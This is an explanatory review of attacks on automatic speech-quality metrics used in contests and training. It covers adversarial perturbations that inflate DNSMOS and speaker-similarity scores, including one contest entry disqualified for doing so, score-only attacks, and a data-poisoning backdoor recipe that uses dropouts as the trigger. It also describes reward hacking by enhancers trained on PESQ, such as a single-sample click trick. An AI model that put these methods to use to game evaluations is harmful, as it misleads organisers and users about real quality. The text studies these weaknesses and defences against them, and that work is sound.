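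A recording may deserve its higher score after such editing, because the changes might remove some leftover noise. To find out, researchers need a measure the editing was not designed to improve, such as a different predictor, a comparison with the clean original, or a listening test. Klement and colleagues' report of July 2026 relies on a different predictor. Ochiai and colleagues' study, published that September, uses all three.

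### Attacking the output of a winning system

REAL-TSE stands for real-world target speaker extraction. Given a recording of several people talking and a separate sample of one person's voice, a system must extract that person's speech. The organisers planned to rank the teams on four measures:

- Token error rate is the word error rate for English, and the same calculation with characters for Mandarin.
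- F1 measures whether the output contains speech when the target person is talking and only then.
- Speaker similarity compares the voice in the output with the voice sample, using a neural network.
- DNSMOS estimates overall quality.

Klement and colleagues, who work at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL), won the track without a time limit. As a separate experiment, they attacked their system's output on the development recordings, which the organisers had provided for testing systems before the contest. They adapted an attack on speech recognisers and minimised

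mean of (|F(x + δ)| − |F(x)|)² + (5 − DNSMOS score)² + (1 − speaker similarity)

Here x is the system's output and |F| is the magnitude of its short-time spectrum. The first term discourages changes to the sound, while the other two push the scores towards their maximums. As in Lin and colleagues' attack on DNSMOS, a tanh function limits the perturbation, this time to 0.01 per sample. The program starts with no perturbation and takes 200 steps with the Adam optimiser. The printed algorithm passes the unaltered recording to DNSMOS, but that would give no gradient, so the actual program must have used the altered one.

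The perturbations were probably well below the limit. With the published learning rate, Adam would usually move the tanh function's input by at most about 0.2 in 200 steps, which changes a sample by about 0.002. Klement and colleagues did not have to tune the loss weights, the learning rate or the number of steps.

| Models attacked | DNSMOS overall | DNSMOS P.808 | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
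| None | 2.83 | 3.33 | 0.52 |
| DNSMOS overall | 4.18 | 3.33 | 0.52 |
| English speaker model | 2.80 | 3.33 | 0.82 |
| DNSMOS overall and English speaker model | 4.11 | 3.33 | 0.82 |
| DNSMOS overall, English and Chinese speaker models | 4.07 | 3.33 | 0.99 |

The token error rate stayed at 0.37 and F1 at 0.88 throughout. Attacking three models at once gave a DNSMOS score only 0.11 lower than attacking DNSMOS alone.

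DNSMOS P.808 is the original single-score version of DNSMOS, named after the ITU procedure for online listening tests. The attack did not target it, and its score did not change. If the speech had really improved from below "fair" to above "good", the P.808 score should have risen too. This is indirect evidence that the speech did not improve, because P.808 is also a predictor and could miss an improvement. The steady token error rate and F1 show that the words and their timing survived, but they are little guide to how the speech sounds. Klement and colleagues call the perturbation barely perceptible, but they did not run a listening test.

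### Suspicious scores and the organisers' response

Several entries on the public leaderboard had DNSMOS scores above 3.5. Even clean VCTK recordings score only about 3.2, and the contest entries came from noisy conversations, many of them recorded at a distance. Klement and colleagues therefore suspected that some teams had unintentionally attacked DNSMOS by training their systems to raise its score.

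Their comparison is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that any team did this. The figure of 3.2 describes one collection and is not an upper limit for natural speech. Two of Lin and colleagues' demonstration clips scored 3.73 and 3.98 overall before any attack. An average above 3.5 over thousands of difficult recordings is harder to explain, but a score alone cannot show how a team achieved it.

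The organisers report in *SLT 2026 REAL-TSE Challenge* that they compared the two DNSMOS scores for every entry and found several with a high overall score but no matching gain in the P.808 score. They also collected listeners' ratings for the top five entries in each track. In the track that MERL won, the overall score correlated only 0.18 with these ratings, compared with 0.47 for the P.808 score.

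The organisers therefore replaced the overall score with P.808 in the official ranking. *PS4* (2026), a paper on another entry, also reports this change. They decided this after analysing the submitted files, so teams could not respond by optimising for P.808. P.808 was the better of the two scores for this contest, but its correlation of 0.47 is still low, and it was unreliable for individual recordings.

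The organisers also ruled one entry invalid because the team, which they do not name, had deliberately added adversarial perturbations to its files to raise both speaker similarity and DNSMOS. They describe some other practices as borderline, such as producing two versions of a recording and submitting the one with the better automatic score. This can exploit a predictor's errors without using gradients, because the version with the better score may be the one that the predictor overrates.

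In the final ranking, which Klement and colleagues reproduce on their project page, the team with the highest P.808 quality score came last of the 11 teams in the track. Its token error rate was 82.7%, the worst of any team. The ranking combined several measures, so a high P.808 score could not decide the result on its own.

### Raising four predictors together

Ochiai and colleagues tested whether a contestant could raise the scores from several quality predictors at once. They used entries from URGENT 2026, where systems had to repair many kinds of damage, including noise, echo, clipping and lost data. In that challenge, automatic metrics first selected six finalists, and listeners then ranked them (Li, Wang and colleagues, *ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge*, 2026).

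The metrics include DNSMOS, NISQA, UTMOS and SCOREQ. Ochiai and colleagues optimised all four together by minimising

(1 − λ) · D(x + δ, x) − λ · (average of the four predicted scores)

D measures the change to the enhanced recording x by combining the absolute differences between the waveforms with those between spectrograms computed at four frame lengths. A larger λ gives more weight to raising the scores. For DNSMOS, the program raised the average of the speech, background and overall scores, although the contest ranks systems only on the overall score.

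Ochiai and colleagues set no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, because they wanted to allow changes large enough to improve the sound. Using four predictors also gave the method a better chance of finding a real improvement. The predictors differ in design and training data, so a change that exploits an error in one may not raise the scores from the others.

The program ran 500 rounds of gradient descent on each recording, starting from very faint random noise. It needed neither the clean original nor access to the system that had produced the recording. The researchers applied it to the output of seven systems (the six finalists and one of the organisers' baselines) on 1,023 test recordings. They used the contest's earlier, non-blind test set because its clean originals are public. The organisers supplied the finalists' audio.

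The table gives the smallest and largest average change across the seven systems.

| Metric | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| DNSMOS (optimised) | +0.24 to +0.52 | +0.50 to +0.75 |
| NISQA (optimised) | +1.04 to +1.31 | +1.67 to +2.06 |
| UTMOS (optimised) | +0.13 to +0.21 | +0.47 to +0.69 |
| SCOREQ (optimised) | +0.12 to +0.20 | +0.28 to +0.46 |
| Distill-MOS (not optimised) | −0.01 to +0.03 | −0.02 to +0.02 |
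| PESQ (not optimised) | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.17 to −0.05 |

All four optimised scores rose for every system. NISQA rose most, and with the larger λ its average score was above 5 for all seven systems. Listeners cannot give a grade above 5, so these predictions must be wrong.

Distill-MOS is a quality predictor that was not used in the contest or the optimisation. The optimisation never changed a system's average Distill-MOS score by more than 0.03. Scores for the original outputs ranged from 3.12 for the baseline to 3.68 for the best finalist, so the baseline's score would probably have risen noticeably if the optimisation had made the baseline sound as good as a finalist.

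The reference-based metrics did not improve either. They barely changed with the smaller λ, and PESQ fell for every system with the larger one. The share of characters that a recogniser transcribed correctly rose for some systems and fell for others, by at most 1.34 percentage points. The perturbation raised the scores from four different predictors but did not generally improve the measures it had not targeted.

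### Moving up the ranking

URGENT ranks the systems on each of 12 metrics, averages the ranks within four categories, and averages the four category scores. Ochiai and colleagues reproduced this calculation for the 24 entries on the leaderboard. They replaced one system's scores at a time and left the other 23 entries unchanged.

| System | Original overall rank | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
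| WR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| subatomicseer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| baird | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GHW | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Ali-Universal-SE | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| RICK2000 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Baseline | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Baseline, DNSMOS alone | 13 | 13 | 15 |

The baseline climbed from 13th to 6th with no change to the model. On this leaderboard, sixth place would have qualified it for the listening test and displaced a real finalist. But the contest chose its finalists using a separate blind test set, where the gain might differ. The gains would also partly cancel out if many teams used the method.

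A larger λ did not always help. GHW and RICK2000 each finished one place lower with the larger value than with the smaller one, probably because the stronger perturbation lowered their rankings on metrics such as PESQ.

Optimising DNSMOS alone raised the baseline's DNSMOS score even further, by 0.68 with the smaller λ and 0.88 with the larger. The new scores were far above any finalist's original score, but the baseline's overall rank stayed at 13 in one case and fell to 15 in the other.

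This happened partly because DNSMOS is one of four metrics in one of four categories, so it contributes only a sixteenth of the final score. PESQ shares its category with only one other metric and contributes an eighth, so losing one place on PESQ cancels out two places gained on DNSMOS. Also, once a system ranks first on a metric, raising its score further doesn't improve its rank on that metric.

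The other scores fell at the same time. With the larger λ, the baseline lost 0.11 on NISQA, 0.17 on SCOREQ and 0.12 on PESQ. Using several predictors therefore protected the ranking against an attack on one of them, but not against an attack on all four.

### Comparing the recordings by ear

For their MUSHRA test, Ochiai and colleagues randomly chose ten English recordings and took the outputs of baird and RICK2000, the finalists ranked first and last in the contest's own listening test. Each listener rated five processed versions of every recording: the two original outputs, both outputs optimised with λ = 0.005, and baird's output optimised with λ = 0.05. The clean speech served as the reference and the unprocessed noisy recording as the low-quality anchor.

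Twelve people who work on speech processing rated the recordings, all using the same laptop and headphones. The researchers excluded one listener who had rated the hidden clean recording below 90 out of 100 on half of the trials. The remaining 11 gave the clean speech an average of 99.9 and the noisy recording an average of 1.6.

| Comparison | Difference in rating | 95% confidence interval | p-value | Equivalence bound |
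|---|---|---|---|---|
| RICK2000 minus baird, both original | +8.48 | +2.5 to +14.5 | 0.011 | 13.4 |
| baird, λ = 0.005, minus original | −0.22 | −2.2 to +1.7 | 0.81 | 1.8 |
| baird, λ = 0.05, minus original | −1.20 | −5.0 to +2.6 | 0.50 | 4.3 |
| RICK2000, λ = 0.005, minus original | −0.65 | −2.6 to +1.3 | 0.47 | 2.2 |

All three optimised versions scored slightly below their originals, and none of the differences was significant.

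The equivalence bounds are more informative than the p-values, since a small test can miss a real difference. For a bound of 1.8 points, the researchers run two statistical tests, one to rule out a true average difference below −1.8 and one to rule out a difference above +1.8. The table gives the smallest bound that passes both at the 5% level. A small test with inconsistent answers would produce a wide bound, so a narrow bound is evidence that any difference is small.

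The bounds in this test reflect how much worse optimisation could have made the speech. The possible improvement was even smaller, with upper limits of about 1.4 and 1.9 points for the two versions of baird's output, and 0.9 for RICK2000's, recalculated from the published confidence intervals.

The predicted scores implied much larger improvements. With λ = 0.05, the four predicted scores for baird's output rose by an average of 0.87 across all the test recordings. If one MOS point corresponds to roughly one of MUSHRA's five 20-point bands, listeners should have rated the recordings about 17 points higher. This conversion is inexact, but the gap between the predicted and actual improvements is too large for that to explain it. The conflict is weaker for the smaller λ, where UTMOS and SCOREQ each rose by only 0.14, or about 3 points by the same conversion.

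The test's main weakness is that it covers only ten of the 1,023 recordings, one language and two of the seven systems. The calculation compares listeners' averages, so the bounds allow for variation between listeners but not for an unusual choice of recordings. That choice may matter, because these listeners preferred RICK2000, although the contest's listeners had ranked baird first. Ochiai and colleagues note that their test also used a different method, and they draw no conclusion about which system is better.

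*The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (2026) describes the contest's own ratings of the six finalists on 840 recordings in nine languages, usually with eight ratings per processed clip. That comes to about 40,000 ratings, compared with 550 for the five processed versions in the MUSHRA test. The contest's ratings do not cover the optimised recordings, so they cannot show whether the result holds for other speech.

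### Hidden predictors and listening tests

Ochiai and colleagues recommend that organisers keep their ranking predictors secret and base final decisions on listening tests. The REAL-TSE organisers similarly advise future contests to keep at least one ranking measure hidden or have people check it. The two groups overlap, since Marc Delcroix helped organise REAL-TSE and co-wrote the URGENT study.

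The results for P.808 and Distill-MOS support the use of a hidden predictor. Neither responded to perturbations made for other predictors, even though Ochiai and colleagues had optimised against four at once. But a contestant could guess which predictor the organisers had chosen and include it in the optimisation. A leaderboard that returns the hidden score also gives contestants feedback, although REAL-TSE allowed each team only three submissions per track, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of queries that most black-box attacks on recognisers need. Hiding the predictor also prevents contestants from checking their own scores, and it does not make an inaccurate predictor more accurate.

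The REAL-TSE organisers also suggest listening to any entry whose scores disagree, as the two DNSMOS scores did in their contest. This would catch a team that had attacked only one predictor. The scores might not disagree if a team had raised all the published ones together, so the organisers also want rules against optimising for the final metrics or using them to choose between outputs.

Letting listeners decide the final result limits what an attacker can gain. In URGENT 2026, an optimised file could help a system reach the final, but the inflated scores would not count there. The system it displaced would still miss the listening test. Having listeners rate every entry would avoid this, but the organisers would need almost four times as many ratings for 23 entries as for six finalists.

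According to *Lessons Learned from the URGENT 2024 Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2025), a lack of time and money limited that year's listening test to 300 recordings. Some contests still rank systems mainly by ear. Cisco, for example, ranks entries in its speech codec contest using a weighted set of listening tests.

Other organisers rely on automatic scores for the final result. Ochiai and colleagues cite a 2026 audio-visual speech enhancement contest as an example, where systems use video of the speaker's face as well as sound. *CF-AVSS* (2026), a paper on that contest, notes that some of the test recordings have no separate clean reference. PESQ and ESTOI therefore cannot score those recordings, which makes an attack on the quality predictors especially damaging.

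Listening tests can be misleading too. *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (2025), an analysis of the previous year's URGENT contest, questions whether the usual five-point test is still reliable for systems that generate new speech instead of filtering the original. A listener who hears only the processed clip could give a high grade to a clear voice speaking the wrong words. URGENT 2026 also measures character accuracy and speaker similarity in its first stage, which can reveal such errors before the listening test.

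## Attacking quality predictors without gradients or through their training data

The attacks on contest scores used gradients from published predictors. An organiser can keep a predictor's parameters secret, but an attacker who can submit recordings and read the scores may still find changes that raise them. Scores suit this search better than transcripts, because the attacker can tell from a rise as small as 3.41 to 3.43 that the last change helped. In 2024, *Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models* used returned scores in this way to attack four image-quality models.

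Alavi and Williamson applied the idea to speech in October 2026. Their benchmark measures how often the same kind of attacker can cause errors in each of four published predictors. A speech generator trained to raise a predicted score may produce speech that triggers the same errors.

### An attacker that sees only scores

The attacker is a policy, a model that learns by trial and error which action earns the highest reward. Here the action is a change to a recording and the reward comes from the predictor's score:

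1. EnCodec's encoder converts the recording into its latent representation.
2. The policy shifts that representation by a fixed amount.
3. EnCodec's decoder converts the result back into sound.
4. The predictor scores the sound, and training makes high-scoring shifts more likely.

Huang and Toda had searched the same latent space, but they used gradients from UTMOS and ran a separate search for every recording. A trained policy can alter a new recording without another search.

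An attack counts as successful if the predicted score rises by more than 0.3 points and at least one independent measure of the speech gets worse. The second condition is meant to exclude recordings whose quality improved, but it is only a rough substitute for listeners' ratings. A change that improves the speech overall could still lower one measure, and a change that raises the score without affecting quality might not count, even though the new score would be wrong.

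### Subtracting the codec's own effect

Passing a recording through EnCodec can change its score even if the policy adds no perturbation. Suppose a predictor gives the original recording 3.0, the unperturbed codec output 3.4 and the attacked version 3.5. The attack counts as a success because the score is 0.5 higher than the original's, but the codec caused 0.4 of that rise and the policy only 0.1.

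Alavi and Williamson therefore compare the attacked version with the unperturbed codec output. This made the largest difference for a predictor they had trained to resist attacks in several spaces. The codec alone raised that predictor's scores by an average of 0.95 points, more than three times the threshold. The attack's success rate was 0.31 relative to the original recordings but only 0.08 relative to the codec output.

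The correction can also help the attacker. The codec lowers UTMOS scores by 0.07 on average, so a policy that then adds 0.35 leaves the score only 0.28 above the original. Without the correction, that increase would miss the threshold.

The corrected rate is the right measure of what the policy learned, but it leaves out an error that an attacker could exploit without any policy. If a predictor adds nearly a point to speech that has only passed through a codec, a contestant could run every file through that codec before submitting it. The codec's effect on the score is therefore worth reporting alongside the success rate.

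### Training several attackers

A policy starts from random values and tries random shifts, so two training runs can produce very different attackers. Alavi and Williamson trained five attackers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines those random choices. The attackers' success rates ranged from 0 to 0.38 against one patched predictor and from 0 to 0.26 against the undefended predictor.

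With only one attacker for each predictor, the result could depend mostly on luck. A researcher who happened to get the 0.26 attacker before applying a patch and a 0 attacker afterwards would conclude that the patch had stopped the attack. If the two results came in the opposite order, the patch would seem to have created a weakness.

Alavi and Williamson recommend judging a defence by the most successful of several attackers, but even five may be too few. If one seed in five leads to a strong attacker, a single training run will fail to produce one 80% of the time, and five runs will all fail about 33% of the time. Success rates are therefore hard to compare between studies that trained different numbers of attackers, because each extra attacker can raise the maximum but not lower it.

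### Results for the four predictors

The benchmark covers NISQA, DNSMOS, UTMOS and SSL-MOS, a predictor built on a self-supervised speech network. The table compares the benchmark's mean success rates with results from white-box attacks.

| Predictor | Mean success rate without gradients | Result with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| NISQA | 0.90 | Average score rose by 1.04 to 2.06 points (Ochiai and colleagues) |
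| SSL-MOS | 0.21 | Score rose by more than 0.3 on 99.9% of recordings (Alavi and Williamson) |
| DNSMOS | 0.14 | Average overall score rose from 2.83 to 4.18 (Klement and colleagues) |
| UTMOS | 0.06 | Score stayed high on badly damaged speech (Huang and Toda) |

NISQA was clearly the easiest to deceive. The order of the other three is much less certain, because their means differ by at most 0.15, while results against a single undefended predictor varied by 0.26 across seeds. A mean can also hide a strong attacker. For example, UTMOS's mean of 0.06 could come from four attackers that always failed and one that succeeded on 30% of recordings.

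The low rates do not show that the predictors are secure, because the attack is weak. It can only shift the latent representation by a fixed amount, without access to gradients. The white-box attack on the undefended SSL-MOS needed only tiny changes to the waveform, so nearly every recording has a close variant that SSL-MOS scores wrongly, and the policy usually did not find it.

The gap between the results is just as large for DNSMOS. Klement and colleagues altered the waveform directly, whereas the policy's changes had to pass through a codec's decoder, so the gap reflects the different search spaces as well as the lack of gradients.

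The result for UTMOS depends partly on how the benchmark defines success. An attack succeeds only if it raises the score by more than 0.3. The recordings that Huang and Toda damaged would count as failed attacks unless their scores rose that much, and the originals already scored too high to leave much room for that. Attacks on UTMOS can therefore have a low success rate in the benchmark even if UTMOS gives high scores to bad speech.

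A single threshold of 0.3 also doesn't account for differences in how widely the predictors' scores are spread. Before Ochiai and colleagues altered any audio, the average scores of their seven speech enhancers spanned 0.16 points on DNSMOS, 0.40 on NISQA and 0.56 on UTMOS. A rise of 0.3 would take the worst enhancer well past the best on DNSMOS, but only about halfway to the best on UTMOS.

Measuring their attack's score increases against those ranges gives a better comparison. With the stronger setting, the attack raised NISQA by four to five times the gap between the best and worst systems, DNSMOS by three to five times the gap, and UTMOS by roughly the gap itself. By this measure, NISQA and DNSMOS look similarly vulnerable, and UTMOS less so. The results still don't isolate each predictor's vulnerability, because the program optimised all four scores together and would have favoured whichever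 were easiest to raise.

NISQA's score was easy to raise in both the benchmark and the joint attack, although they used different search methods in different spaces. Alavi and Williamson did not run a listening test, so their success rates do not show how often listeners would have disagreed with the higher score. They have released their code, the outputs of their runs and a preregistration, which would make it easier to add a listening test.

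### Changing the predictor instead of the recording

The attacks described so far alter the audio that a trained predictor receives. An attacker can also tamper with the rated recordings that developers use to train the predictor, which is called data poisoning. A poisoned model may contain a backdoor, a learned response to a signal that the attacker chose in advance, called the trigger.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the stage of the system's life cycle. Adversarial examples belong to the class it calls evasion, which an OECD summary of the taxonomy lists separately from poisoning.

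| | Adversarial example | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | The recording that the model will process | Some of the training recordings and their ratings |
| Source of the error | A weakness that the model already has | A false rule that the model learns from the altered data |
| Signal in the audio | Usually a perturbation computed for one model | A trigger that works on many recordings |
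| Attacker's role after training | Must supply the altered recording | None, if the trigger occurs naturally |

Poisoning also works against recognisers. *VenoMave* (2020) describes an attack that makes a recogniser output a word the attacker chooses. In one experiment, the attack used an average of 117 seconds of poisoned audio, or 0.14% of the training data.

### A dropout as the trigger

Ren, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *EventTrojan*, built a backdoor for quality predictors. In their hypothetical scenario, a company that runs online meetings uses a predictor to detect bad connections. A competitor poisons the training data so that the predictor gives a high score whenever a connection drops out. The company's software then does not allocate more bandwidth, and its customers continue to hear broken speech.

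Ren and colleagues first tried an artificial trigger, a half-second noise at a fixed frequency added to the end of a recording. It worked, but an attacker would have to join every meeting to play it. Dropouts already happen when a network loses packets of audio data, so an attacker who uses them as the trigger does not need to do anything after training.

The program makes a poisoned recording as follows:

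1. It computes the short-time spectrum and measures how much the spectrum changes from each frame to the next.
2. It marks the stretches where this change exceeds a threshold based on the recording's average. These are the parts that contain sound.
3. It finds the longest such stretch and inserts 0.2 to 0.5 seconds of zeros at its midpoint.
4. It replaces the recording's MOS with the attacker's target, such as 5.

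The researchers chose a run of zeros as the trigger partly so that ordinary pauses in speech would not activate the backdoor. A pause usually contains some room noise, while a run of zeros has no energy at any frequency.

They poisoned 3% of the training data. The attacker does not need to know the predictor's design or how its developers will train it. With f as the predictor, G(x) as a recording with the gap inserted, and t as the target score, ordinary training on the mixed data amounts to

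minimise Σ Loss(f(x), listeners' MOS) + Σ Loss(f(G(x)), t)

The first sum covers the clean recordings and the second covers the poisoned ones. The developers are minimising prediction error, as they intend, but they don't know that some of the ratings are false. Because the gap reliably occurs with a rating of 5, the network can reduce its error by learning that association while still scoring other recordings normally.

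### Success rates and clean accuracy

Ren and colleagues trained NISQA and SSL-MOS on two collections, one of 59,709 phone recordings and one of 11,564 meeting recordings. They counted an attack as successful if the predicted score for a recording with a gap was within 0.5 points of the target. They measured accuracy on clean recordings by the correlation between predicted scores and listeners' ratings.

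| Recordings and predictor | Success, target 5 | Success, target 1 | Clean correlation without poisoning | Clean correlation with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, NISQA | 98.9% | 99.7% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Phone, SSL-MOS | 99.8% | 99.5% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Meetings, NISQA | 97.2% | 99.0% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Meetings, SSL-MOS | 98.0% | 99.0% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A developer who checked only the correlation on clean recordings would have little reason to suspect the model. With a target of 5, the artificial noise succeeded between 88% and 98% of the time, less often than the gap.

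The results for a target score of 5 are more convincing than those for a target of 1. A gap in the middle of a word should make speech sound worse, so a score above 4.5 is hard to explain without the backdoor. With a target of 1, an unpoisoned predictor would also lower its score, though probably by less. The paper gives no success rates for unpoisoned predictors on the recordings with gaps, which would have separated the effect of the backdoor from that of the gap itself.

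Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5-point limit is arbitrary, and they also propose a measure that doesn't depend on choosing a limit. It rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, calculates the success rate for every possible limit, and takes the area under the curve. For errors between 0 and 1, this area equals 1 minus the average error. On the phone recordings, both predictors reached 0.96 with a target of 5. If the original scale runs from 1 to 5, that is an average error of 0.04 × 4, or 0.16 points. For NISQA on the meeting recordings, the area was 0.92, or an average error of about 0.32 points on the same scale.

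These tests used artificial gaps made by the same program as the gaps in the training data. Real packet loss may look different, for instance if the meeting software fills the gap with a guess at the missing sound, so it may not activate the backdoor. If the clean test recordings had included many real dropouts that activated it, the predictors would have given high scores to bad recordings, and the correlation on the clean recordings should have fallen by more than 0.01. Either few of these recordings contained real dropouts, or many real dropouts did not activate the backdoor.

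People can hear the triggers, which are dropouts of up to half a second, although the paper's title calls them "imperceptible events". But listeners would not notice the attack, because dropouts are common in online calls.

### A voice as the trigger

Ren and colleagues also designed a backdoor for voice conversion contests, in which systems make one person's speech sound like another's. The organisers publish recordings of the target voices, so an attacker knows which voices every entry will try to imitate. The attacker poisons a training clip by converting it to one of those voices and changing its rating to 5. A rival team that evaluates its system with the poisoned predictor then gets high scores even if its conversions are poor.

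When the researchers used the same conversion system for poisoning and testing, at least 99.97% of the scores came within 0.5 points of the target. In practice, the rival would use a different system. The researchers tried combinations of four systems, and the backdoor usually still worked, but the lowest reported success rate was 63%. The predictor may therefore have partly learned to recognise one system's characteristic flaws instead of the target voices.

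A later attack, *Ouroboros* (2026), also uses a naturally occurring trigger. It poisons the training data of a speech enhancer so that clean speech activates the backdoor.

### Removing the backdoor

Many methods for detecting backdoors were designed for classifiers and test whether any label is unusually easy to produce. A quality predictor returns a number instead of a label, so Ren and colleagues tested more general methods: pruning, which removes parts of the network, and fine-tuning, which continues training on new data.

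After 20% pruning, the backdoor in the NISQA model for meetings still worked 94% of the time, but the model's correlation with listeners' ratings on clean recordings fell from 0.94 to 0.84. Fine-tuning had little effect in most cases. At best, it reduced the backdoor's success rate to 55%, on the meeting recordings.

Checking the training data might be easier than repairing the model. The attack needs hundreds of recordings with an obvious gap and a perfect rating of 5, which is rare for an average of several listeners' grades. A developer who listened to the top-rated clips would probably notice something wrong. An attacker could vary the false ratings to make them harder to spot, but the experiments used the same target score for all the poisoned recordings in a training set.

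## When training against a metric exploits its errors

A speech quality metric can give bad speech a high score even when nobody has poisoned its training data or set out to attack it. Some developers train noise suppressors and speech synthesisers directly to raise the score. If the metric overrates some kinds of bad speech, a system trained this way can learn to produce them, which researchers call reward hacking.

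### Changing the generator instead of one recording

An attacker looks for a perturbation δ that raises the metric's score f(x + δ) for a single recording x. A developer trains a generator G, such as a speech enhancer, by adjusting its weights θ:

maximise average over x of f(G(x; θ))

An attack that tries to raise a metric's score and a generator trained to raise it can exploit the same errors. An adversarial example is usually made for one file, but a trained generator applies what it has learned to every recording it processes, much like a universal perturbation.

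A developer also has no reason to limit how much an enhancer changes the sound, because an enhancer is supposed to change it. The resulting artefacts can be obvious to a listener, but a developer who checks only the score will miss them.

### An enhancer trained only on PESQ

PESQ can be exploited even though engineers designed it by hand and it compares the output with the clean original. In *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained an enhancer only to maximise PESQ. They used a slightly modified version of PESQ that provides gradients, and trained on VCTK-DEMAND, the noisy speech dataset that Lin and colleagues also used. For comparison, they trained the same network to minimise the squared error between its output and the clean speech.

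One of their other measures was SI-SDR, the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio. Leglaive, Fraticelli and colleagues (2024), in *Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task*, define it for clean speech s and an output ŝ as

SI-SDR = 10 · log₁₀(‖βs‖² / ‖ŝ − βs‖²), with β = ⟨ŝ, s⟩ / ‖s‖²

The factor β scales the clean speech to fit the output as closely as possible, so volume does not affect the result. The difference between the two counts as distortion. At 20 dB, the distortion has a hundredth of the speech's energy, and at −20 dB it has a hundred times as much. SI-SDR does not model hearing and, like squared error, is very sensitive to short delays.

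| | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR | ESTOI | DNSMOS | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 dB | 0.79 | 2.69 | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 dB | 0.87 | 3.13 | 7.6% |
| Trained on PESQ (the "PESQetarian") | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 dB | 0.84 | 2.06 | 8.5% |

The output's PESQ score of 3.82 would have counted as state of the art on this test set. But its score on POLQA, PESQ's official successor, was far below that of the noisy input, and its DNSMOS score was also lower. The words were still recognisable, since a speech recogniser made about as many errors as before.

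Ten audio experts then rated ten randomly chosen clips from 0 to 100. For each clip, they heard the clean speech, the noisy input and the outputs of three enhancers, unlabelled and in random order. They rated the squared-error model's output above the noisy input. The PESQetarian's output received the lowest ratings, below even the noisy input. De Oliveira and colleagues attribute the low ratings to high-pitched artefacts. The test was small, but its results are consistent with the other metrics.

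### A click that raises PESQ

The third enhancer in the test learned to raise PESQ while making SI-SDR as low as possible, which favored distortions that PESQ ignores. It put a very loud click at the start of every output. De Oliveira and colleagues had to remove the click before the listening test because the speech was inaudible next to it.

They then added the click to the noisy recordings without running an enhancer. Replacing the first sample of each recording with the value 666 raised the average PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46, high enough for fourth place on a public leaderboard at the time.

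The trick exploits two steps in the PESQ calculation. PESQ first matches the loudness of the two recordings by comparing their total energy. A three-second clip with an average amplitude of 0.1 has a total energy of about 480, and the click adds about 444,000. PESQ therefore gets the recording's level wrong and greatly underestimates the noise. The click itself is left out of the comparison because PESQ fades each frame in from zero, which multiplies the first sample by zero.

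De Oliveira and colleagues also ran an adversarial-style attack on PESQ, adjusting the samples of six noisy recordings one recording at a time. They left the first and last few hundred samples alone to rule out the click. After 25,000 rounds, average PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73.

### PESQ as one part of the training objective

Few developers train on PESQ alone. They usually add it to a loss that keeps the output close to the clean speech. De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026) tested this combination on two enhancers, SB-SGMSE+ and SEMamba, in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*

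Twelve audio experts heard pairs of outputs from three versions of SB-SGMSE+, each trained with a different weight on PESQ, and chose the better output in each pair. The last column shows each version's strength, calculated from these choices. The chance that one version beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

| Weight of PESQ | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR | Strength with listeners |
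|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 4.32 | 19.4 dB | 0.534 |
| Medium | 3.56 | 4.40 | 13.2 dB | 0.371 |
| High | 3.73 | 4.22 | 7.7 dB | 0.095 |

The metric scores cover only VCTK-DEMAND, while the strengths also cover a second, harder collection. Based on these strengths, listeners would prefer the version without PESQ to the medium version 59% of the time and to the high version 85% of the time.

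The version with a high PESQ weight has nearly the same PESQ as the PESQetarian, but its POLQA is 4.22 instead of 1.46, so the other parts of the loss prevented a collapse. The medium weight gave the best POLQA and raised PESQ by 0.65. But on VCTK-DEMAND, where the recordings are like those used in training, listeners chose that version about as often as the one without PESQ.

The speech enhancer SEMamba is trained with a second network that imitates PESQ. This training raised PESQ from 3.35 to 3.42 on VCTK-DEMAND but lowered it from 2.21 to 2.16 on the harder collection. The second network was trained on a small set of recordings and was inaccurate on others, so the enhancer partly learned that network's errors instead of PESQ's. Listeners preferred the version trained without the second network (p = 0.030).

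Developers may miss such problems because three composite scores that researchers often report alongside PESQ, called CSIG, CBAK and COVL, are partly calculated from it. De Oliveira and colleagues found that PESQ accounted for 59%, 69% and 91% of the variation in these scores, respectively, so they provide little independent confirmation of an improvement in PESQ.

### One artefact in every output

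Enhancers can exploit trained quality predictors in the same way. In *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks*, Close, Hain and Goetze (2024) built a predictor that was more accurate than NISQA on NISQA's own test sets, then trained enhancers to raise its score. On its scale, where 1 corresponds to a MOS of 5, clean speech averaged 0.67. An enhancer trained only to raise this score reached 0.88, but its output was meaningless sound with an SI-SDR of −29.7 dB.

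Other versions mixed the predictor's score with a loss based on the clean speech. They did remove noise, but they also added the same speech-like sound to the first half second of every output. The more weight the predictor's score had, the louder the sound became. Close and colleagues suggest that the predictor had learned to associate such a sound with high ratings. Recordings in VCTK-DEMAND usually begin with a short pause, so the enhancers could add the sound in a consistent place.

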